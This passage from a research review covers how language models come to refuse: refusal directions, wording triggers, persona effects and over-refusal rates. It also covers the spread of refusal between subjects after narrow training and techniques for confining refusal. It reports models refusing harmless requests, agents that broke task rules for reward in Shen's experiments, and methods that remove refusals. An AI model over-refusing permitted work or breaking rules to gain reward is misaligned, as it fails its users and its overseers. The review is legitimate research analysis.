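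The moral subspace formed during pretraining. Its cosine similarity to its fully pretrained form was 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning on example replies, the first stage after pretraining, reduced the similarity to 0.757, equivalent to a rotation of about 40 degrees. Later stages hardly changed it. Paraphrasing the test passages did not lower the accuracy of the moral direction, which is some evidence that it was not just detecting memorised wording.

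The second step was to look for the refusal direction in the pretrained model. Reblitz-Richardson calculated a possible precursor by comparing harmful and harmless requests at the marker just before the reply. Its cosine similarity to the finished refusal direction was low, at 0.155, though random directions with a similar spread would rarely exceed 0.070. The similarity did not grow in the later part of pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that training after pretraining built most of the refusal mechanism (also called the refusal gate).

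The gate seems to be newer than the moral subspace, but the contrast is smaller than the headline comparison of 0.155 with 0.999 implies. The 0.999 is the moral subspace's similarity to itself within pretraining, whereas the 0.155 is the gate's similarity between a pretrained model and one that has been through refusal training. The equivalent figure for the moral subspace is 0.757. Storing information about refusal at a chat marker is also of little use during pretraining, which may have lowered the gate's similarity further.

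The third step was to swap activations within 42 matched pairs of requests. In a typical pair, one request is for help embezzling an employer's money and the other is for help managing it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson ran the model on one request, replaced some of its activations with those from the other, and measured how far this moved the model along the refusal direction. Repeating the swap with only the part of the activations inside the moral subspace showed how much of the effect depended on moral content.

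In the first 23 pairs, a full swap lowered the refusal score by 0.083. Swapping only the moral subspace lowered it by 0.028, and swapping only the harm direction lowered it by 0.026. Swapping three random directions had almost no effect. The harm direction could therefore account for nearly all of the moral subspace's effect on refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson then widened the set of moral directions from one to 16. For comparison, the same procedure measured the effect on moral judgement, using a direction that separates approving from disapproving verdicts. The table gives each effect as a share of a full swap's effect.

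| Moral directions included in the swap | Effect on refusal (%) | Effect on moral judgement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 46 |
| 8 | 22 | 59 |
| 16 | 24 | 66 |

As the set widened, moral judgement kept responding to more of it, but refusal levelled off at 22% to 27%, below the 33% produced by the harm direction alone. Even the widest moral subspace excluded 76% of what moved refusal.

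That three-quarters may still be related to harm, because the harm direction itself lies partly outside the moral subspace. But the harm direction alone accounted for only a third of the full effect, so Reblitz-Richardson's claim that refusal in Olmo "reads the harm percept" is incomplete. Some of the other two-thirds may come from information about harm that one direction cannot capture, and some from wording, since even closely matched requests differ in words such as "embezzle" and "honestly". The swaps cannot distinguish these possibilities.

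### Limits of the test, and other models

The difference between refusal and moral judgement in Olmo could be due to chance. A related measure of the gap was estimated at 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. Refusal levelled off again in the second batch of 19 pairs, but moral judgement was not measured again.

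The swaps also measured movement along an internal direction instead of actual refusals, and Olmo refuses erratically. Reblitz-Richardson wrote requests of increasing severity, from help with a monthly budget to help laundering money from a crime. Olmo refused only about 17% of the most serious ones, and its refusals did not rise steadily with severity. It refused 62% of another set of harmful requests.

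Another result complicates the claim that refusal does not depend on moral judgement. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgement direction from Olmo's activations at one layer, refusals on that second set rose from 62% to 74%. Removing random directions had no effect. So refusal and moral judgement are connected, but it is unclear whether moral content feeds into refusal or the two directions only share some mechanisms.

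Refusal in Llama 3.1 8B seems to draw on much more of the model's moral knowledge than refusal in Olmo does. At the layer chosen for comparison, moral content in Llama reproduced 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement, compared with 43% and 53% in Olmo. The harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal in Llama. Ablating Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while random ablations left it at about 75%.

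The results for two other models are less clear. In Qwen2.5 7B, moral content reproduced 54% of the effect on refusal, compared with 38% for the harm direction. But with only 19 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson could not tell whether refusal depended on moral content as much as judgement did. In gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers, the refusal direction was closer to harm than to other moral content, but this is only a correlation because Reblitz-Richardson did not run the swaps on this model. In small samples, arguments in the model's reasoning could also change its decision from refusing to complying, or the reverse.

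### Refusal triggers

The case that refusal responds to wording comes mainly from researchers who trained models to refuse and then checked what else they declined. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) define a refusal trigger as the wording left in a harmful training request after the signs of harmful intent are removed. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video also contains the phrase "can you help me" and the harmless act of making a video. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing too.

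Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn harmful training requests into harmless ones while keeping as much of the content as possible. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving them legally. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it.

They then took a version of Llama 3 that someone had already modified to stop it refusing, and trained it to refuse the original harmful requests. Before this training, it refused 3.63% of the rewritten requests. After training only on refusals, it refused all of them. When harmless examples had 80% of the weight in training, it refused 71.37%. We can learn little from the 100% figure, since a model trained only on refusals may refuse everything.

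The second result is more useful because Xue and colleagues also tested looser rewrites, such as turning the filing cabinet request into a general question about safely obtaining documents from an office. The model trained with harmless examples refused 45.38% of these looser rewrites, compared with 71.37% of the closer ones. Similarity to the harmful examples therefore raised the refusal rate, but refusing so many quite general questions suggests that the model had also become more inclined to refuse overall.

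Xue and colleagues looked for the same pattern in activations. They trained Llama 2 to refuse and gave it everyday questions from the Koala collection. For each question, they found the most similar refusal triggers, using the cosine similarity of activations at the final position in the later layers. The questions the model refused were more similar to these triggers than the questions it answered were.

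There is a simpler explanation for this than the one Xue and colleagues give, that the triggers cause over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's activations at the end of the prompt cluster by whether it will refuse the request. The retrained Llama 2 refused nearly 95% of the triggers, so its activations at that position for any other request it refused might resemble those for the triggers, however the request was worded. Comparing activations at the end of the request, before refusal forms, would have been a better test.

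Researchers also disagree about where wrongly refused requests lie in a model's internal representations. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that, along a general refusal direction, the harmless requests a model refused lay among the requests it answered. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern at the end of the request, but at the last marker the wrongly refused requests lay among the other refused ones. The answer may therefore depend on which part of the model and the text researchers measure.

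Stronger evidence for triggers comes from changing the training data. Xue and colleagues trained the modified Llama 3 with two sets of harmless examples, one of about 22,000 ordinary instructions and one of only 248 examples based on the triggers.

| Test of the modified Llama 3 | Before refusal training (%) | Ordinary harmless examples (%) | Trigger-based harmless examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
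| Refusals of everyday questions (Koala) | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| Refusals of school maths problems | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| Refusals of harmless requests that seem harmful | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |

The much smaller set greatly reduced over-refusal but also somewhat reduced safety. When Xue and colleagues replaced it with looser rewrites, the refusal rate for everyday questions rose from 21.11% to 54.56% and then to 60.34%. The result evidently depended heavily on how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones. Boundary pairs are based on the same idea.

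Triggers do not explain everything in the table, though. The model trained with ordinary examples refused almost all the school maths problems, which have little in common with requests about burglary. This looks more like refusing by default than responding to particular words. The figures come from a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which may miscount some replies.

### Training on reasons instead of stock refusals

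A model might pick up such cues because of the requests in its training data or because of the replies paired with them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the requests the same and changed the replies. Refusals in training sets typically open with a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explain why the request is harmful. Kim and Kim trained some models on both parts, some on the stock statement alone and some on the explanation alone.

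The researchers used pretrained models with no refusal training, so that other refusals could not influence the results. They then trained each model on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and a larger language model judged whether its replies to test questions complied. The next table gives the share of requests that the models answered. The models should answer XSTest's safe questions and refuse the harmful requests, which come from a test called MaliciousInstruct.

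| Training replies | Llama 3.1 8B, safe (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful (%) | Mistral 7B, safe (%) | Mistral 7B, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement and reasons | 39 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Stock statement only | 48 | 2 | 56 | 1 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 6 | 75 | 6 |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80 | 5 | 83 | 8 |

Dropping the stock statement from training raised compliance with safe questions from 39% to 71% in Llama and from 49% to 75% in Mistral. For instance, the Llama model trained on both the stock statement and the reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained only on reasons gave instructions. Both refused to explain how to blow up a house. Safety fell slightly, with compliance on MaliciousInstruct rising by four to six percentage points. On a second set of harmful requests, compliance did not change in Llama and rose from 1% to 4% in Mistral.

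Specific reasons helped more than general ones. Stating in a reply that counterfeiting money was illegal, for example, made the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from similar harmless ones than stating that "this kind of behavior" was illegal.

The words of refusal were only part of the problem, because any fixed opening seems to make it easier for a model to learn to link a few words in the request directly to the first words of the reply. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every reply that gave only reasons, Llama's compliance with safe questions fell from 71% to 44%. Using 15 different stock refusals instead of one raised compliance from 39% to 55%.

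To see which words Llama relied on, Kim and Kim measured how removing parts of a question changed the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply. They classified the results for 79 safe XSTest questions by hand, which involves some judgement. The most influential words carried the question's meaning in 78 cases for the model trained only on reasons, but in only seven for the model trained on both parts. In 48 of that second model's cases, the most influential words just sounded risky.

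In another experiment, the researchers added the stock refusal only to training replies to requests containing one chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". Choosing "shoot" lowered compliance with harmless questions containing that word from 88% to 72% and had little effect on most other questions. The effect was weaker for some words. Compliance with "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any other word was chosen. With 50 questions per word, the difference between 36% and 42% is only three questions.

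All the models in these comparisons learned from the same harmful requests, but they responded to different cues. Choosing which requests a model should refuse therefore doesn't determine which cues trigger its refusals, and the form of the replies it learns from can make it rely less on wording and more on meaning. Kim and Kim found the same pattern when they put example replies in the prompt instead of training on them.

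### The model's persona

Refusal can depend on how a model represents itself, as well as on the harm and wording of a request. A chat model has internal representations of traits such as compliance or hostility, which together make up a persona. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that a compliant persona can prevent a refusal from appearing in the reply. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the effect was stronger in Llama.

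The persona acted in the later layers, apparently after the model had detected harm and formed a signal to refuse. Its direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it was not simply the reverse of refusal. A model could therefore detect the same danger in a request under two personas but refuse under only one. For refusal to depend on danger alone, training has to make it stable across personas as well as sensitive to harm.

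### How closely refusal is tied to danger

Most of the evidence suggests that refusal in finished chat models depends partly on how harmful a request is. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that refusal depends mostly on harm and less on alarming wording. The strongest evidence that refusal responds to wording comes from models that researchers had just trained on a few hundred harmful requests. Commercial developers use more varied data and several stages of training, so their models may rely less on single words, but the over-refusal that Röttger and colleagues found in Llama 2 shows that finished models can rely on them too.

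Of these models, Llama 3.1 8B has refusals that most plausibly draw on moral content, although they also depend heavily on persona. It is also one of the models that Goel and colleagues found turning away people who disclosed suicidal thoughts, so a model that draws on moral content may still refuse when an answer would not be dangerous. In Olmo 3, the link between moral content and refusal is narrower, with a single harm direction explaining about a third of the swaps' effect on refusal. Qwen2.5 probably lies between the two. The evidence for gpt-oss-20b is only correlational, and for closed models it is only behavioural, such as o3's different replies to the two wordings of the pyrotechnics question.

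In all these models, "danger" means harm in general. *HARC* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to couple its harm and refusal directions, which could make refusal depend more on harm and less on wording. To make refusal specific to one hazard, a developer would have to couple the refusal direction to that hazard's representation instead.

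## Does training a model to refuse one subject make it refuse others?

Training a model to refuse one subject usually makes it refuse others, including harmless ones. The evidence on what triggers refusal suggests why. If harm in general triggers it, training a model to refuse requests involving one kind of harm should make it more likely to refuse requests involving other kinds. If wording triggers it, the model should also start refusing harmless requests worded like its training examples. How far refusal spreads depends largely on what else is in the training data and how broad the refused subject is.

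### Refusing political manipulation

López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda and targeted persuasion. They trained one version on about 40,400 refusals and no harmless requests. They tested it on 6,000 separate manipulative requests, XSTest's safe questions, and three general collections of harmful requests (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak). They used Llama Guard 3 to classify each reply to the general collections as safe or unsafe.

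After four passes through the training data, the model refused 84.75% of the manipulative requests, up from 9.47%. Although its training covered only political requests, its unsafe replies on the general collections fell from about 26% to almost zero, and its refusals of safe XSTest questions rose to 74%.

The model gives fewer unsafe replies, so it seems to have learned something about danger, but general caution would have the same effect. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the safety gain from the rise in over-refusal in this version.

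Their other versions give a better idea of how much of the gain came from caution. They also trained some of these on harmless requests, with the penalty for drifting described earlier. The table shows results after 12 passes, averaged over two training runs.

| Training data | Manipulative political requests refused (%) | Unsafe replies on general collections (%) | Safe XSTest questions refused (%) | Harmless political requests refused (%) |
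|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 83.6 | 0.2 | 70.0 | 63.6 |
| Refusals and general harmless requests | 76.0 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 31.0 |
| Refusals, general harmless requests and harmless halves of boundary pairs | 74.8 | 19.0 | 9.0 | 1.8 |

With harmless examples in the training data, the model still refused about three-quarters of the manipulative requests. But its unsafe replies rose back to about 20%, compared with 26% originally, so most of the apparent safety gain disappeared along with the over-refusal. The remaining six or seven points may be real transfer from political manipulation to other harms. This estimate is rough, because the versions also used slightly different sets of refusals and the penalty for drifting may have undone some real transfer.

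Training on many kinds of harm seems to work much better. ThinkSafe, the recipe that López-Ávila and colleagues adapted, trained the same model on general harmful requests. In its published results, the model gave unsafe replies an average of 5.6% of the time on the same three collections and had an over-refusal rate of only 1.2% on XSTest, though the two teams may have run the tests differently.

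López-Ávila and colleagues also tried adding 11,955 harmless requests that sound dangerous to the training data, such as questions about shooting in a video game or liquidating a company's assets. Adding them greatly reduced over-refusal on XSTest. Their effect on safety is unclear, because unsafe replies fell according to the paper's main text but rose according to a figure caption. The caption is more plausible, since the version trained only on refusals already gave almost no unsafe replies.

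### Boundary pairs

Training on general harmless examples nearly eliminated over-refusal on XSTest, but the model still refused 31% of harmless political requests. López-Ávila and colleagues designed boundary pairs to reduce these refusals. For each harmful training request, an automated generator writes two new requests about the same event or institution. One asks for facts, history or an explanation, and the other asks for something the model should refuse, such as propaganda, incitement or demeaning content. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, while the other asks the model to argue that its enforcement of the policy was malicious.

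The generator's targets are a clear difference in 40% of pairs, a borderline one in 40%, and a mixture in the other 20%. It discards off-topic pairs. Training teaches the model to refuse the harmful half of each pair, while the drift penalty keeps its replies to the harmless half close to those of the original model. The main test of boundary pairs added only about 5,000 harmless halves to the existing refusals.

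They tested the result on 1,539 new pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request. Adding the harmless halves to the training data cut refusals of harmless requests from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model therefore answered 443 more harmless requests and 64 more harmful ones. The starting figures come from a model that had already learned to refuse political manipulation, not from the original Qwen3-8B.

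Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that the model refuses requests at the rates in this test. Trained without the harmless halves, it would correctly refuse about 92 harmful requests and wrongly refuse 9,900 × 0.3294 ≈ 3,261 harmless ones. Trained with them, it would correctly refuse about 88 and wrongly refuse about 412. Including them would therefore let through about four more harmful requests and prevent about 2,849 wrong refusals. Even then, fewer than one in five refusals would be correct. Real users would probably see fewer wrong refusals, since most of their harmless requests would be further from the boundary.

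Training on harmless political requests can reduce over-refusal on politics without reducing it on other subjects. In one comparison, adding the harmless halves of boundary pairs cut Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless political requests from 53.0% to 4.6%, but its refusals of safe XSTest questions stayed at 13.2%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, political over-refusal fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while XSTest over-refusal rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. A developer who trains a model to refuse one subject may therefore need boundary pairs to prevent refusals of harmless requests on that subject, and more general examples to prevent them on other subjects.

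Repeating the training with a different random seed changed over-refusal by at most eight percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the large effects of boundary pairs. But López-Ávila and colleagues did not finish checking for near-duplicates between training and test requests, and some of the requests are poor. One harmless question asks about the effects of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan, which never happened. The labels also reflect a particular policy on what to refuse. Another developer might want its model to help argue that a border agency acted maliciously, since this is ordinary opinion writing.

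### Refusing other subjects, harmful or not

Plain refusal training makes refusals spread to other requests in much the same way when the subject is not politics. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) trained six open models to refuse requests about crime, hate, health, legal matters or sex, one category at a time. In the simplest version, each model was trained on about 700 requests from its category, all paired with stock refusals, and on no harmless requests. The 30 resulting models refused 93% to 100% of new requests in their own categories, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless requests.

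Several of the supposedly harmful categories are not dangerous. One health request is "Write three words on feeling unwell today", and one legal request asks for three terms defining a court verdict. Some of the training was therefore on refusing harmless subjects, and the models learned this as readily as they learned to refuse crime. For example, Gemma 3 4B refused 1.0% of the legal requests before it was trained on them and 99.2% afterward.

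Over-refusal was worse for these milder subjects. Gemma 3 4B refused 90.8% of harmless requests after refusal training on legal matters and 83.4% after training on health, compared with 57.0% for crime and 18.6% for hate. One possible reason is that a request for three legal terms looks much like any other request for three words, so the model had little besides the label to distinguish them.

Kasliwal and colleagues also tested a more selective method that changes only a small part of the model. It caused much less over-refusal, but refusal still spread between categories. Llama 3.1 8B originally refused 75.0% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests. Training it to refuse requests about crime raised this to 95.2%, and training it to refuse requests about legal matters raised it to 95.9%, so the mild legal requests increased refusals of general harms just as much as the criminal ones did. Refusals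 of harmless requests rose from 1.2% to 2.6% after training on crime and to 6.2% after training on legal matters.

Refusal therefore seems to have spread to other harms here without the severe over-refusal seen in Qwen3-8B. But the harmless requests in this test were easier than XSTest's. A typical one asks for three adjectives to describe a day. Each result also comes from a single training run.

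Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) ran a clearer test of harmless subjects in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. They trained models to decline ordinary tasks outside their intended job, as a business might do to stop a shopping assistant from giving coding advice. In one experiment, they trained Mistral 7B to answer six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles and judging the sentiment of reviews, and to refuse maths and programming. In another, they reversed the two groups. They then tested the models on question answering and general requests, neither of which appeared in training.

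All the models also had a standing instruction to answer only the permitted tasks. The table shows how often they refused the unfamiliar ones.

| Method | Refusals when language tasks were permitted (%) | Refusals when maths and programming were permitted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 42 | 28 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 28 | 52 |
| Preference training | 54 | 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 79 | 96 |

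After plain fine-tuning, the models refused at least 95% of the forbidden tasks and no more than 1% of the permitted ones. In the first experiment, the fine-tuned model refused unfamiliar tasks less often than the model with only the instruction, but in the second it refused them more often. These are averages, and the rates differed widely between tasks. Kasliwal and colleagues trained their models only on refusals, and those models came to refuse nearly everything. The contrast suggests that including examples of requests the model should answer can keep refusal from spreading.

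Circuit breakers spread refusal much further. This method changes the model's activations for forbidden requests until they no longer resemble the originals, which disrupts the reply, and keeps activations for permitted requests close to the originals. Yunis and colleagues wanted refusal to spread, so they would count 96% as a success, though a developer who wanted to suppress a single subject would see it as a failure.

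They also found that refusal spread further under plain fine-tuning when the refused examples covered more kinds of task. Refusal also seems to spread further when the training covers a broader category of harm. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced circuit breakers, describes separate training on six categories of harm. Training worked well within each category, but training on broad categories, such as harmful and illegal activities, affected the other categories more than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

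### Removing refusals from one subject

If training a model to refuse one subject affects its refusals on others, training it to stop refusing one subject might too. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, using versions of Mistral and Qwen with 7 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 620 to 700 cybersecurity requests that it refused, then trained it to make those refusals less probable, which requires no examples of harmful answers. They repeated the experiment with 637 requests about a subject they call "safety", then measured refusals in seven domains.

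| Domain tested | Mistral, original (%) | Mistral, cybersecurity refusals removed (%) | Mistral, safety refusals removed (%) | Qwen, original (%) | Qwen, cybersecurity refusals removed (%) | Qwen, safety refusals removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
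| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

When Mushtaq and colleagues removed a model's cybersecurity refusals, its refusals in other domains mostly remained. The main exceptions were safety refusals in Mistral, which fell by 30 percentage points, and sensitive-content refusals in Qwen, which fell by about ten. Removing safety refusals affected other domains much more. In Mistral, refusals about bias fell from 96.5% to 39.5%, and cybersecurity refusals fell almost as far as when the researchers removed them directly.

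"Safety" is a much broader subject than cybersecurity, which probably explains part of the difference. Mushtaq and colleagues took the safety requests from four general safety benchmarks and had GPT-3.5 sort them into the seven domains. The wider effects fit the circuit breaker finding that training on broad categories affects other subjects more than training on narrow ones. In Qwen, the training method may also have contributed, because they could remove cybersecurity refusals by training a small set of added weights but had to retrain the whole model to remove safety refusals.

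Mushtaq and colleagues call these side effects "emergent misalignment", a term from research in which models trained on insecure code gave malicious replies to unrelated requests. But Mushtaq and colleagues measured only refusal rates, and a model that answers more questions about bias has not necessarily become malicious. Their narrower finding is that removing refusals in one domain can remove them in others.

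Removing safety refusals also reduced refusals in other domains. Adding refusals from those domains, along with ordinary harmless instructions, during the removal partly reversed this loss. In Mistral, the refusal rate for cybersecurity recovered to 69.5%, slightly above its original level, but the rates for bias and privacy reached only 56.5% and 18.0%. In Qwen, the cybersecurity rate recovered from 13% to 55%, still far below the original 93%.

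The repair worked better in a version of the experiment that trained the models on compliant answers instead of only discouraging refusals. Mistral's refusal rate on bias returned to 96.0%, close to the original level. But the repair also spread to cybersecurity, raising the refusal rate there to 99.0%, far above the original 67%. In Qwen, the same method restored the refusal rate on bias to only 85.0% and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 71.7% to 63.0%.

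Mushtaq and colleagues also asked whether they could have used the original model to predict the damage. They gave Mistral 200 requests from each domain and calculated the direction along which that domain's activations varied most at an early layer. They used cosine similarity to compare the directions for cybersecurity and safety with the activations for requests in the other domains. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety requests, while the safety direction overlapped with those for all the other domains. This matches the pattern of damage in Mistral.

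If this held up, a developer could check which subjects overlap before changing refusals and add training examples to protect the ones at risk. But Mushtaq and colleagues removed refusals on only two subjects, and one was a broad mixture that would probably overlap with the others. The similarities may also reflect shared vocabulary, as harm directions calculated from ordinary datasets often do.

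### Why a few examples can have wide effects

Some of this spread may occur because the models had already learned to refuse many kinds of request. New training could strengthen or weaken their existing refusal mechanism without teaching them anything about a subject. The best evidence comes from models that lost their refusals and then regained them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models from two families that began answering harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000.

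Starting the model's reply with words such as "I'm sorry" also restored many refusals, without any training. Those words contain no information about which requests are dangerous, so the models must have kept that information. According to the paper, harmless fine-tuning mainly disrupted the link between recognising harmful intent and refusing. This agrees with the earlier finding that models represent harm and refusal separately.

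*Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes using a single example of a refusal to restore refusals in models that had been fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. Success rates for harmful requests varied by only one or two percentage points depending on which model had written the refusal. One refusal cannot teach a model about many separate hazards, so it must reactivate something the model had learned earlier.

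Qwen3-8B had also been through its developer's safety training before López-Ávila and colleagues trained it on political refusals. Their training may have made its existing refusal mechanism easier to trigger, which would explain why it affected responses to both dangerous requests and harmless XSTest questions. Training a model that had not already been taught to refuse on the same political data would test this explanation.

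Models also seem to use the same parts to produce different kinds of harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified weights that helped models write one type of harmful answer but were less important for ordinary tasks. They then set those weights to zero. Removing the weights for malware also substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions.

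Removing these weights made harmful answers much less common even when Orgad and colleagues prevented the models from refusing, and the models often produced incoherent text instead. This may be why removing the weights for malware affected so many kinds of harm, whereas removing cybersecurity refusals left most other refusals intact. Removing the weights damaged a shared ability to write harmful answers, while removing the refusals changed whether the model used that ability. The altered models also refused more harmless questions about financial advice, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to the closeness of financial advice to subjects that the models had learned to refuse.

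### Learning to follow rules in one task

Safety training can also affect other tasks when it teaches a model to follow rules while doing a task instead of refusing it. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied this in Qwen3.5-4B, a small model acting as an agent with software tools. The tasks had explicit rules, such as a limit on calls to an outside service, but the agent could earn a higher reward by breaking them. Shen trained one version on the task reward alone and another with a fixed penalty for breaking any rule.

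Training on tasks about allocating resources and using an outside service carried over to quite different work, in which the agent had to publish a product with up-to-date test results and approvals, and the requirements could change as it worked. The version trained on reward alone completed 53.1% of 64 attempts without breaking a rule, compared with 89.1% for the version trained with the penalty. Both versions did all the required work, so the penalty-trained version did not follow the rules by doing less.

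Transfer was weaker, with an improvement of 10.9 percentage points, when Shen combined the changing requirements with changing permissions. In a separate experiment, Shen trained the agent on repairing software and reporting test results, then tested it on allocating resources. Profitable rule-breaking fell from 45.2% of attempts with reward alone to 27.4% with the penalty. When the rules allowed the agent to use more resources, the version trained with the penalty also did more work than the version trained with reward alone.

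These agents seem to have learned to check what they were allowed to do, which is more selective than the general caution in Qwen3-8B's political training. When the penalty-trained agent had a larger allowance on the original service tasks, it used it lawfully in 93.8% of attempts. But the rules were written into each task, so the agent did not have to recognise an unstated danger. Comparing it with the version trained on reward alone may also exaggerate the penalty's benefit, because reward training had taught that version to break rules. On the service tasks with a limited allowance, the original model broke the rules in 27.1% of attempts, the version trained on reward alone in 75.0%, and the version trained with the penalty in 8.3%.

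## Which techniques confine refusal to a chosen category of request?

Adding harmless examples to the training data limits how far refusal spreads, but developers have to retrain the model if they later want it to refuse something else. Four other techniques give more direct control. With refusal tokens, the model labels its reason for refusing before it replies. Conditional steering adds a refusal direction to the model's activations only when a request matches a chosen subject. Safe-completion training grades the danger of the answer instead of the subject of the question. A separate classifier can stop the most capable model from answering questions about a hazard.

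Each technique can keep most refusals within the chosen category. All of them work even if that category isn't dangerous, although the written policies behind safe completions and some classifiers do mention danger.

### Refusal tokens

A refusal token is a marker that a model produces at the start of a reply to show that a refusal follows. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on data with this token added to every refusal and a different one added to every ordinary answer. The trained model starts each reply by predicting one of the two tokens, and the rest of the reply usually matches it. A developer can make the model refuse whenever the probability of the refusal token passes a threshold, and can change the threshold without retraining.

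In another version, the researchers used five refusal markers, one for unsafe requests and one for each of CoCoNot's four kinds of request that a model cannot properly answer. Suppose, for one request, the model gives the ordinary marker a probability of 0.80, the "treats the model as human" marker 0.15 and the safety marker 0.05, so it would normally answer. If the developer sets a threshold of 0.1 for the "human" marker alone, the model refuses this request, and the threshold for unsafe requests does not change.

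Jain and colleagues trained the model on general conversations, roughly 10,000 refusals, and roughly 1,000 harmless requests that resembled the refused ones. They then lowered the threshold for the two categories their models refused least often. The table compares this with lowering the threshold in a model with only one refusal marker.

| Requests refused | Five markers, no threshold (%) | Five markers, lower threshold for two (%) | One marker, lower threshold (%) |
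|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as human (lowered) | 85.2 | 90.1 | 93.8 |
| No determinate answer (lowered) | 85.6 | 93.6 | 88.5 |
| Incomplete | 88.8 | 90.1 | 95.0 |
| Unsafe | 99.2 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Needs abilities the model lacks | 85.4 | 89.2 | 94.8 |
| Similar requests it should answer | 11.6 | 11.9 | 22.8 |

With separate markers, refusals rose by five and eight percentage points in the two chosen categories, and over-refusal hardly changed. Refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities also rose by almost four points, so the separation was imperfect. With one marker, lowering the threshold raised over-refusal from 13.3% to 22.8%.

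Jain and colleagues also suppressed each marker in turn, which reduced refusals in the matching category and had little effect on the others. The exception was requests that treat the model as human, many of which it still refused. Many of those requests also fit another category. If someone asks which shares to buy, for example, the model could refuse because it has no current prices, because it has no access to the person's investments, or because financial advice is risky. A developer can control categories separately only if the model can distinguish them.

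The one-marker model also refused in 46 of the 323 cases where it had produced the marker for an ordinary answer. Something other than the marker must therefore cause some of its refusals, and a threshold can't prevent those.

Harmless examples near the boundary reduced over-refusal more than the markers did. Without those examples, the model refused about 32% of the requests it should have answered, whether or not it used a marker. Adding them lowered this rate to 18.2% without a marker and 13.3% with one.

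The researchers found the same need for such examples when the refused subject was harmless. They trained models to refuse about 2,000 questions that had unclear dates or concerned events too recent for the models to know about. When the training data contained no similar questions that the models should answer, the refusal rate on ordinary trivia questions rose from almost zero to about 15%. Even 200 refusals had some effect. Adding one answerable question about dated events for every refusal prevented the rise.

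Refusal tokens don't depend on a request being dangerous. Four of the five categories pose no particular danger, and neither do questions about recent events. The model refused unsafe requests more reliably than any other kind, but it refused 99.2% of them even when trained without the tokens. Unsafe requests may be easier to recognise, or the training data may have covered them better.

### Conditional activation steering

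Conditional activation steering leaves the shared refusal mechanism alone and builds a specific trigger for it by hand. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, write its rules in the form "if the request is about hate speech or adult content, then refuse". The model's weights don't change. Instead, a program checks the model's activations as it reads a request and steers it towards refusal if they meet the condition. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

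h′ = h + f × α × v

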